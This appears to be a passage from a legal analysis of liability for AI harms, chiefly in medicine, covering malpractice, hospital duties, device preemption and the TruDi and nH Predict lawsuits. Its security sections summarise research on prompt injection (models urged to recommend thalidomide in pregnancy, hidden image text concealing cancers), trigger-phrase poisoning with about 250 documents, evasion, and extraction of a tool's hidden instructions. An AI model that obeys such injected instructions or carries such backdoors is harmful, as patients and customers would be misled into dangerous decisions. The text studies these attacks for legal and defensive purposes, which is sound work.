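Medical chatbots and software agents are easy targets for hidden instructions because they read text that strangers may have written. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, ran 216 simulated conversations between patients and three inexpensive commercial models. In half of them, a program altered the patient's message before the model received it. In one scenario, the attack promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea.

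The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 altered conversations and in 4 of the 108 ordinary ones. On those figures, the chance that the injection caused a particular unsafe recommendation is 98 in 102, or about 96%. In 75 of the altered conversations, the models still made the recommendation two turns later, after the simulated patient had asked about safety. That weakens any argument that a careful patient would have discovered the error.

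Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of October 2025. The attack worked in all five attempts on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five attempts are too few for a reliable rate, and newer models have since replaced all three. A developer that argues its model has improved should produce test results for the version the patient used.

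In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) ran 594 attacks on four models. They used medical images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers and added instructions to report that everything looked healthy, sometimes in text too small or faint for a doctor to notice easily. The last column applies the doubling-of-risk formula to their results.

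| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection | Chance that the injection caused a given miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 75% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 55% |

A patient whose only evidence was the Claude 3 Opus figure would narrowly lose. A weak model helps the defendant, because it might have missed the cancer even without the attack. The patient's expert should run the patient's own image through the model with and without the hidden text, which would be much better evidence than an average over 18 other patients.

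Clusmann and colleagues tested three safeguards: telling the models to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model supervise the first, and combining the two. The ethical instruction cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, so it stopped more than half of them. None of the three worked on the other models. A claimant who argues that the developer should have written a better instruction would therefore usually lose on causation.

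Limiting what the model can read and do is more promising. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends isolating retrieved documents and checking where they came from. It also says that prompt injection is often more pressing than poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. A hospital could require a doctor to approve every prescription, and a bank could confirm each new payee with its customer.

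The likely claimants, patients and bank customers, could sue the deployer in negligence or contract, or the application developer in negligence. Either defendant's strongest argument is that the attacker came in through the claimant's own device. In the second experiment by Lee and colleagues, code in the user's browser changed the message before it left the computer. If malware on a patient's laptop did the same, the hospital could fairly argue that it had no control over the point of attack. It could not argue this if its own system had retrieved a document containing the attacker's instructions.

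### Poisoning

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 large language models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. This is evidence against an argument that once reassured developers, that attackers would need to corrupt a fixed share of the training data and so growing datasets would make attacks impractical.

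In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the text in The Pile, a popular public dataset, with false medical information. They found that models trained on it were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as clean models on the benchmarks that developers usually rely on. After these two studies, a developer will find it hard to say that poisoning was unforeseeable or that good benchmark scores ruled it out.

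This evidence is limited, partly because gibberish is easy to notice and unlikely to hurt a patient. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, but in another test, further training on clean data gradually weakened the attack. Vassilev and colleagues point out that poisoning is difficult outside the laboratory because the attacker needs some control over training. Their real-world examples are Tay, Gmail's spam filter and a service that identifies malicious software, all of which kept learning from new data after release. The argument that poisoning was foreseeable is therefore strongest against a developer whose product learns from what the public sends it.

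Causation is the main weakness. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the poisoning attack by Alber and colleagues increased harmful answers by 4.8%. If that is a relative increase, the chance that poisoning caused any one harmful answer is below 5%. If it means 4.8 percentage points, poisoning was more likely than not the cause of a given harmful answer only if the unpoisoned model gave harmful answers less than 4.8% of the time. Either way, an attack can seriously harm the public without any individual patient being able to prove that it caused their injury.

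Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* and estimated that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning, and sometimes years. They expect the source to be especially hard to find when several hospitals train a model together without sharing their data. Their attack scenarios are hypothetical, but both the scenarios and the estimated delays seem plausible because a poisoned model's mistakes look like ordinary ones.

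Developers can also fairly argue that they should not be expected to have experts screen all the training data, which *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls impractical and prohibitively expensive. The claimant can answer that they could have checked the model's outputs instead. Alber and colleagues compared models' answers with a database of established medical relationships and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. That shows a safeguard was available by 2025, but one research project does not make it customary.

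A patient would normally sue the developer in negligence or product liability, or the hospital in negligence if the hospital had trained the model further on its own records. The claim against the hospital can be much stronger. Suppose a technician adds 300 false reports to the 20,000 in a training set the hospital controls (invented figures). The login records may identify the technician, and an expert can retrain the model without the false reports and check whether the patient's result changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe a related technique, poison forensics, which traces a wrong output back to the malicious examples in the training data.

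### Evasion

Real attackers often use simpler methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent websites had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not calculated patterns of noise. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, an American identity-checking company, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks and fraudulently claim unemployment benefits. The attempts included masks and deepfakes.

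These examples make evasion highly foreseeable in fraud prevention. They also suggest a better argument for breach, which is that the developer never tested its system on a cropped picture. The lack of a complete defence against calculated attacks does not excuse that failure.

The best-known defence, adversarial training, adds altered examples to the training data with their correct labels. It usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. A developer of scan-reading software could therefore argue that adversarial training would have prevented one error on a tampered scan but caused several on ordinary scans. Unless the claimant can show otherwise, this is a strong argument under the risk-utility test. Precautions outside the model do not reduce its accuracy. Attackers who can't see inside a model often have to query it many times (typically fewer than 1,000 with recent methods),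 so a developer could limit or investigate repeated near-identical queries.

Causation is easier to prove when the original input still exists. If the hospital has both the scanner's file and the altered copy, an expert can run the model on each and compare the results. If somebody painted a pattern on a vehicle to confuse a drone, no unaltered image exists, so the expert would have to reconstruct the scene without the pattern.

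An injured person would sue the developer in negligence or product liability, or the deployer if it failed to protect the input. In most fraud cases the deployer is the direct victim, and it can sue the developer only if their contract allows it.

### Copied models

Model extraction rarely harms anyone except the model's owner, who would naturally sue the copier. The owner usually loses sales or licence fees. A rival company that copied the model may well be able to pay damages, but it is difficult to identify a law that it broke.

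Copyright is a poor basis for a claim against someone who copies a model. Siva Kumar and colleagues explain that it protects the code as a written work, whereas a copier reproduces what the model does and normally writes different code to do it. In 2016, researchers showed that they could rebuild models from the answers of online prediction services. One affected company replied that intellectual property law would still deter thieves, but Siva Kumar and colleagues doubted that it would.

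Trade-secret law is more promising. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the copier must have used improper means. Reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how it works, is not improper under the Act. A copier that only queried the model will rely on that exception. EU law has a similar exception, though a valid contract term can remove it.

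In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit held that using a program to collect millions of a competitor's free online life-insurance quotes could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A model's owner could argue by analogy that it sells individual answers, not the pattern behind millions of them. The argument is stronger if the copier also lied to gain access. In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, filed in Massachusetts in 2025, the developer of a medical search tool accused a rival of using another person's medical credentials and prompt injection to extract the tool's hidden instructions.

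A contract claim may be simpler, because terms of service can forbid customers to train a competing model on the outputs, and the owner then needs to prove only the breach and the loss. Those terms do not bind a stranger who later downloads a copy that the customer has published. Disputes over scraping, the automated collection of website content, are a partial guide to what courts will accept, since scrapers copy posts that people wrote and model extraction copies only a model's behaviour. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that a federal judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss claims that a company had illegally scraped Reddit's content to sell for AI training.

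A model's owner can prove copying with logs that show an unusual number of queries, or by showing that the copy repeats the original's odd mistakes. The same logs might help an outsider's claim. Attackers sometimes copy a model to practise evasion on it, so a developer that ignored obvious extraction may have missed a warning of the attack that followed.

### Privacy attacks and the need for concrete harm

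Membership inference works because a model usually fits its training examples better than new ones. If a model's prediction for a record is unusually confident, the record was probably in its training data. Revealing this can be harmful in itself. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, knowing that somebody took part in a study of patients with a rare disease reveals their diagnosis. Inversion can produce a picture of a person, but usually one that only approximates the training images.

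In American federal courts, such a claim must meet the standard for harm set in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, compared people's names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and wrongly put alerts on the files of 8,185 people. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose files had been sent to other businesses had standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court. The other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm because nobody else had seen the false alerts. A risk of future harm could support a request for a court order, but it was not enough by itself for damages.

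The ruling leaves most people in the training data of a leaky model without a federal claim for damages. If researchers only show that a hospital's model reveals who was in its training set, each patient is in the position of the 6,332. A patient whose employer learned of her HIV diagnosis through the model is in a far better position, because courts have long recognised the disclosure of private facts as a wrong.

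Cases between those two are less certain. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), the Third Circuit allowed a claim by a former employee after hackers published her data on the dark web, although nobody had misused it yet. A judge in California dismissed a suit over Google's AI assistant Gemini, with permission to amend, because the claimants had not been specific enough about what data Google accessed or what harm might follow (Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*). State courts do not have to follow *TransUnion*, so some claimants may prefer to sue there.

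Harm is easier to establish under European law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person can claim for distress. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that claimants must show harm as well as a breach, but that the harm does not have to be serious. The English Court of Appeal took a similar view in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), where a company had posted police officers' pension statements to old addresses. The court accepted that people can recover compensation for a well-founded fear that somebody will misuse their data. The sums are usually small, so these claims make financial sense mainly when many people sue together.

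A person whose data was exposed would normally sue the hospital or developer that trained the model. Causation is hard to prove for any of these attacks. Membership inference gives only a probability that the person's data was in the training set, and the attacker may have learned the same information from another source, such as a stolen spreadsheet. Copyright adds little, because it doesn't protect facts such as a diagnosis, though the owner of a photograph might have a claim if the attacker reproduced it closely.

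### Ranking the attacks

The table lists the attacks from the strongest overall basis for a claim to the weakest, and a 1 marks the strongest in each sector. This ranking is an editorial judgment based on the five tests, and no court has ranked these attacks.

| Attack | Most likely claim | Strongest defence | Healthcare | Defence | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known unpatched flaw | Patient or customer against the deployer, in negligence | The fix was too recent to install safely. | 1 | 2 | 2 |
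| Supply-chain tampering | Injured person against the supplier, in product liability or negligence; customer against the deployer, in contract or negligence | The usual checks found nothing wrong. | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Prompt injection | Patient or customer against the deployer or application developer, in negligence or contract | The attacker came in through the claimant's own device. | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Evasion | Injured person against the developer, in negligence or product liability | A more resistant model would have been less accurate. | 4 | 3 | 5 |
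| Poisoning | Injured person against whoever trained the model, in negligence or product liability | Nobody can link the false data to this output. | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Extraction | Owner against the copier, for breach of contract or misuse of trade secrets | Reverse engineering is lawful. | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Inversion or membership inference | Person in the training data against whoever trained the model, under privacy law | The claimant suffered no concrete harm. | 6 | 7 | 7 |

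In healthcare, physical injury usually satisfies the first test, and hospitals can generally pay damages. The ranking of attacks therefore depends mostly on safeguards and causation, and attacks on ordinary software rank higher on both. Privacy attacks rank above extraction attacks because medical data is unusually sensitive.

Every claim is weaker in defence, where immunities protect governments and often their contractors. Supply-chain tampering best supports a claim because a contractor's immunity generally depends on having delivered what the government specified, and a tampered component doesn't meet that specification. Evasion ranks higher than it does elsewhere because armed forces expect an enemy to disguise its vehicles, so a contractor can hardly argue that evasion was unforeseeable. Secrecy may still keep the claimant from proving what input the system received.

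The economic loss rule changes the ranking in finance. Prompt injection comes first because a misdirected payment is an exact sum and usually leaves a record, the customer has a contract with the bank, and payment-security rules may also apply. Supply-chain tampering moves down because the supplier may have no contract with the customer who lost money. Extraction moves up to third because a trading model is valuable only while it stays secret, and trade-secret law compensates financial loss directly.

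## Healthcare claims against clinicians, hospitals and device makers

Most medical cases involve an ordinary software mistake rather than an attack on the software. The patient has to decide whether to sue the clinician who used the software, the hospital that bought it or the company that made it. If software led an insurer to stop paying for care, the patient may also have a claim against the insurer.

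### Clinicians who follow or reject the advice

A clinician's risk of facing a malpractice claim, meaning a claim for professional negligence, depends on whether they follow or reject a machine learning system's advice and whether that advice is right or wrong.

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician followed it | Low risk, because the advice led to the right treatment | Moderate risk, depending on whether a competent clinician would have noticed the error |
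| Clinician rejected it | High risk, because the records show a correct warning that the clinician overrode | Low risk, because the clinician protected the patient |

The columns depend on hindsight, but a court asks what a competent clinician would have done at the time, before anyone knew whether the advice was right.

A clinician who follows wrong advice from a machine learning tool is not automatically negligent. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) expects English defendants to argue that a clinician who reasonably relied on a tool breached no duty, which would leave the patient to pursue the developer or supplier. That argument is strong when the error was hidden, for example because the tool used an outdated diagnosis that the doctor could not see, but weak when a glance at the patient's chart would have revealed it. Because chatbots sometimes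 invent facts, Clyde & Co advises clinicians to record what they asked the chatbot and how its answer fitted the patient.

Lawyers disagree more about whether clinicians are liable for rejecting advice that turns out to be right. In 2019 the law professor Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted that malpractice law would require machine diagnosis in some areas once machines were demonstrably better than doctors. Berz disagrees, arguing that the legal test is what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on, which average accuracy doesn't settle. On this view, a doctor has a duty to use or follow a tool only if the hospital has validated and endorsed it and the doctor has enough information about how it works and about the particular output to make a judgment.

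Rejecting an alert can be reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and the software catches 47 of them but also raises alerts on 95 scans without a bleed. Of its 142 alerts, 95 are false (a false discovery rate of 67%), so a radiologist who rejects an alert is usually right. Scans without an alert are much less likely to be misclassified, because only 3 of 858 contain a bleed (a false omission rate of about 0.3%).

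A doctor can't ignore an alert merely because most alerts are false. In *Marriott v West Midlands* (1999), a general practitioner did not send a man back to hospital when he was still unwell eight days after a head injury, and the man turned out to have a fractured skull with bleeding inside it. An expert supported the doctor, but the Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence because a bleed was unlikely but could be disastrous. A radiologist who dismisses an alert has a good defence only if they looked carefully at the scan first.

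### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Few AI malpractice cases reach a verdict, so researchers have asked people to judge hypothetical ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025. More than 1,300 laypeople read about two radiologists who were sued, one for missing a brain bleed and the other for missing an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions, one of which did not mention AI. The other four varied in whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rate.

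In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When participants were told the false omission rate of an AI that had missed the bleed, only a third sided with the patient.

Bernstein attributes this to people assuming that AI is always right until they see its error rates. That would explain why participants had more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicted the software. It less obviously explains the fall from a half to a third, because in that case the radiologist and the software agreed. Participants may have reasoned that if a tool that rarely misses a bleed missed this one, the bleed must have been hard to see. Either way, a radiologist's lawyer should try to put the error rates in evidence.

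A follow-up study published in March 2026 tested a case in which the software flagged the scan but the radiologist still saw no bleed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors were randomly assigned to one of two versions. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in her duty when she read the scan only once, after the alert, compared with 53% when she read it both before and after the alert.

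The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33 points if the two groups were equal in size. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be modest. The second reading did not help the patient, since the radiologist missed the bleed both times, but jurors seem to have treated it as a sign of care. That is partly reasonable, because a first reading without the software at least shows that the radiologist formed her own view.

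Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists may avoid disagreeing with AI because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". If they do, patients undergo unnecessary follow-up tests, which raise healthcare costs.

### Whether expert judges see it differently

Most countries, including England, decide malpractice cases without a jury, and German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues therefore put the same case to 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026).

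The case involved Ella, a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed by a chemotherapy dose. It had four versions, in which the hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

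| Recommendation and decision | US laypeople | German physicians | German laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | about 6.1 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

The study tested Nicholson Price and colleagues' concern that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice when it recommends unusual but better treatment. In all three groups, accepting and rejecting the non-standard dose received statistically equivalent scores. If jurors cared only about standard care, accepting it should have scored much worse. Rejecting standard advice scored lowest in every group, which makes sense because that doctor departed from both the AI's advice and ordinary practice.

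The German physicians rated accepting the non-standard dose as highly as accepting the standard one. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the physicians gave the AI's advice comparatively more weight. The finding matters in Germany because such physicians may serve as experts. However, the sample came from four academic hospitals, whose doctors may be unusually comfortable with new technology.

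The study varied whether the advice was standard, and Ella was harmed in every version, so the results don't cover all four cases of right and wrong advice. Participants also found every decision fairly reasonable on average, with no average score below the scale's midpoint of 4, whereas most of Bernstein's participants sided against the radiologist in several versions. The difference may come from the question, because it is easier to say that a careful doctor could have made the same decision than to choose who wins the case.

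Unlike jurors at a trial, participants in vignette studies read a short text alone, hear no cross-examination and don't have to persuade anyone else. Tacconelli and colleagues also told participants that causation was not in dispute, although it often decides real cases. They excluded many people under rules set in advance, including nearly half of the 2,291 Americans, and collected the answers in 2023 and 2024, when fewer people had used AI. The experiments are good evidence that AI's output can affect how people assign blame, but much weaker evidence of how often a real radiologist would lose a case. English judges who apply *Bolam* may also react differently from either group.

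### Hospitals and their own mistakes

If the radiologist was careless, the patient can usually sue the radiologist's employer as well. This is harder in the United States, where many doctors are independent contractors, though a hospital may still be liable if the patient reasonably believed that the doctor worked for it. A claim about the hospital's own decisions does not depend on who employed the doctor. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a hospital must itself use reasonable care to maintain adequate equipment, oversee those who practise medicine there, and enforce policies that protect patients. Not every state recognises such a broad duty. The taskforce thinks NHS Trusts in England have a duty they cannot delegate.

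A hospital may be careless if it relies only on official authorisation when choosing a tool. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* explains that most AI devices reach the American market without required testing on patients. It also describes a study in which researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. A hospital buying a new device therefore has good reason to ask for test results from similar hospitals.

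The hospital should also test the tool on enough of its own patients to reveal poor performance. Suppose, again with invented rules, that the hospital accepts a scan reader if it catches at least 90% of the bleeds in a local test. A tool that really catches only 81% would still pass about 24% of the time if the test included 20 bleeds. With 200 bleeds, it would pass less than once in a thousand tests. A claimant's expert should ask whether the hospital ran a test, how many bleeds it included and who the patients were. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a diabetes tool that is less accurate for some ethnic groups, a weakness the doctor using it may not know about.

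Hospitals and device makers agree that a tool should be monitored once it is in use, but not on who should do it. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that hospitals generally want developers to do it, because flaws in an opaque system are hard to see from outside. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Both positions have merit, but a developer cannot know that a hospital has changed its scanner unless somebody tells it. A patient's strongest claim against the hospital will usually concern a change that only the hospital knew about.

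If a careful second look takes two minutes, the 142 alerts in the earlier example add almost five hours of work for every 1,000 scans. A hospital that buys the software without staffing those hours makes it likely that staff will rush some checks. Managers are then more responsible for the failure than the radiologist on duty. Staff also need a way to work when the software is down, which was an issue in *Kidd v. Springhill*.

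American patients generally can't hold a hospital strictly liable for a defective tool. In *Cafazzo v. Central Medical Health Services* (1995), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused to treat a hospital as the seller of a defective jaw implant, because it provided treatment rather than selling products. Patients therefore have to prove that the hospital was careless, or sue the maker.

### Clinicians as liability sinks

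Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians will take the blame for systems they cannot control. NHS guidance leaves the final decision to a healthcare professional, so the clinician must accept the software's recommendation or replace it with their own. But the clinician did not choose the training data, may not understand the output, and may trust the software too much, a tendency called automation bias.

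Patients also have financial reasons to sue the clinician rather than the developer. They need ordinary medical experts to sue the clinician, whose employer is vicariously liable and can afford to pay. A claim against the developer requires technical experts and proof of a defect, and in England the Consumer Protection Act may not cover the software. An English clinician or employer who pays can claim a contribution from the developer, but must prove that the developer was also liable, and the contract may exclude the claim.

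In the Alabama case *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023), a family brought a wrongful death claim involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim reports that the developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

The argument is less convincing about who pays. The NHS normally covers damages for negligence by its hospital staff, so the clinician rarely loses money. Lawton and colleagues reply that vicarious liability still requires a finding that the clinician was at fault, and that involvement in serious errors can lead to depression, anxiety and even suicide among clinicians. The law also protects a clinician who reasonably relied on the software. If the patient cannot recover damages from the developer either, the patient bears the loss, despite having had even less control over the system than the clinician.

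Lawton and colleagues would redesign the software instead of only changing the law. Their diabetes tool would predict blood test results and the risk of a heart attack under each treatment, for the doctor and patient to discuss, instead of telling the doctor to start insulin. That gives the doctor a more familiar role and a better reason to accept responsibility. The redesign would not help with software that sorts a queue, because no doctor is present when the sorting happens.

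### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants legislators to address liability for clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on 2 November that the AMA's issue brief gave physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the AMA also targets clauses that make customers cover a vendor's losses.

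The AMA went further in the policy it adopted later that month. Bettelheim reports that it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A hospital, insurer or vendor that requires physicians to use a product should be responsible for its harmful errors. The AMA had already stated in an earlier policy, quoted by Nashville Medical News, that whoever mandates the use of AI must take on all applicable liability.

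The argument for holding hospitals liable is most persuasive when they require clinicians to use a tool. A radiologist who must use a machine learning system to read scans cannot avoid its risks, but the hospital can choose another product or negotiate a better contract. Holding the hospital liable also means the patient still has someone to sue.

A general shield for physicians is harder to defend. Malpractice law already protects a physician who acted reasonably, so the shield would matter most when the physician should have noticed the error. It would also spare careful physicians the expense of being sued, but patients would have to sue the companies instead. Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen, quoted by Medical Brief, says that patients may struggle to learn how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design and prove that the AI caused the harm, while the defendants blame one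 another.

The wording "used as intended" could also let a developer argue that any physician who missed an error had misused its product, since many manuals tell physicians to check every output. If the shield protected physicians who followed the software but not those who overrode it, it would add to the pressure to defer that Baird describes. The RISE Act would protect developers when professionals use their tools, so together with the AMA's shield it could leave some patients with a claim only against the hospital.

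### Warnings that go to the doctor

Device makers have two special defences in American law. One is the learned intermediary rule, which most states follow. Under this rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device can meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor can weigh the risks for that patient.

To prove causation in a failure-to-warn claim, the patient usually has to show that a better warning would have changed what the doctor did. If a surgeon testifies that he already knew about the risk, or would have used the device anyway, the claim normally fails. California has been more generous to patients since *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about a device for electroconvulsive therapy. The state's Supreme Court held that a patient can also win by showing that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent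 person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment.

The rule assumes that a doctor stands between the product and the patient. This fits a surgeon who uses a navigation system but not a queueing tool, because no radiologist has seen the scan when the tool gives it a low priority. The managers who bought the tool were the people who needed to be warned that nobody had tested it on the new scanner. *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017) supports that argument. A man suffered serious complications after an operation with a surgical robot, and the Washington Supreme Court held that the maker had to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. When someone takes advice directly from a consumer chatbot, no doctor is involved, so the rule should not apply.

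### Why the route to market matters

The second defence is preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Supreme Court treats a successful claim for damages as such a requirement, so the defence depends on whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has set requirements specific to the device.

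In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a pacemaker wire failed and the patient needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the wire through the 510(k) process because it was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Supreme Court held that this clearance did not preempt the patient's claims, because the process focused on equivalence more than safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, in which the FDA examines a device's own safety and effectiveness, and after which the maker can't make changes that affect safety without permission. The Court noted that this review took about 1,200 hours on average, compared with 20 for 510(k) clearance, and held that federal law preempted the Riegels' claims.

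| How the software reached the market | What the FDA mainly reviewed | Effect on a patient's state-law claims |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | The device's own safety and effectiveness | Mostly preempted under *Riegel* |
| 510(k) clearance | Similarity to a device already on sale | Usually survive under *Lohr* |
| De Novo, for new types of device with low or moderate risk | The device's risks and the controls needed for its type | Unsettled, because the Supreme Court has not ruled |
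| Not a medical device under federal law | Nothing | Device preemption does not apply |

A patient injured by an approved device can still bring a "parallel" claim, which relies on a state duty that matches a federal one. For example, if the developer of an approved scan reader released an update outside the terms of its approval, the patient could argue that the developer breached both duties. Under *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the patient cannot sue merely because the developer deceived the FDA.

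Most AI devices reached the market through comparison with earlier products, so *Lohr* should let most claims continue. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that those earlier devices often had no AI. *Lohr*'s reasoning therefore applies especially well, since similarity to an older product is weak evidence that a new algorithm is safe. The patient's lawyer should check the device's FDA record before drafting the complaint.

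### The TruDi lawsuits

TruDi is a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. TruDi had been on sale for about three years by then, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters found that the FDA had since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. By November 2025 the reports described injuries to at least 10 patients, two of whom allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

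Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a sinus operation on 23 June 2022, and she alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, Marc Dean, who injured a carotid artery. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to make room for her swollen brain. Donna Fernihough had a stroke after Dean operated on her in May 2023. She alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool, ignored Dean's warning about unresolved problems, and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these allegations.

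Acclarent denies the allegations and says that it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. That could be a strong defence in Texas, where a company that only sells a product is usually not liable for its defects, with exceptions such as when the seller helped to design it. Fernihough's allegations about the decision to add AI may therefore be evidence both that Acclarent was careless and that it did more than sell TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury. Both suits were continuing in February 2026, and no court had decided whether the AI was at fault.

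Dean's role complicates the claims about warnings. If he told the company about the problems, as Fernihough alleges, Acclarent can say that he needed no warning. Her lawyers can answer that he was not an independent intermediary, because Acclarent paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. Ralph's lawyers evidently see him mainly as a source of evidence. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) links to a January 2025 motion to compel information from him as a non-party. The patients in these cases have blamed the product, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the liability-sink argument.

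### Why counts of reports cannot prove cause

The rise from 8 reports to at least 100 cannot show whether the rate of reports per operation increased without data on how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi in each period. Taking the later count as 100, reports grew 12.5-fold. If operations grew by the same factor, the rate did not change. Many American courts look for a doubling of risk, which would require operations to have grown no more than 6.25-fold. No public figure establishes how much they grew, and the later period was also somewhat longer.

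The reports have other weaknesses. Anybody can file one, several may describe the same incident, and publicity can prompt people to report events they would once have ignored. They include malfunctions that hurt nobody as well as injuries. A report also doesn't prove that the device failed. Reuters found 16 reports that Medtronic's AI heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. After its own review, Medtronic said the device had missed only one.

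Even a real increase would not prove that AI caused it. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses, while the injury reports mostly concern the displayed position of the instruments. Ralph and Fernihough need evidence linking the new software to errors in that position. An expert could compare the logged instrument positions with scans taken after surgery, then use the older software to repeat the procedure on a model. If the same error occurs, the AI did not cause it, though the product may still be defective.

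Reports are more useful for proving what a company knew, provided that they arrived before the patient's operation. Ralph's operation took place about eight months after Acclarent announced the change, so most of the 100 reports probably came too late to help her prove what the company knew.

### Insurers that stop paying for care

Software can also harm patients by helping an insurer decide what to pay for. *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in 2023, concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient's care after a hospital stay should last by comparing the patient with earlier ones. Gene Lokken broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home care too early, and his family paid for about a year until he died. The claimants say the company used the tool's predictions in place of doctors' judgment.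 UnitedHealth says nH Predict is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

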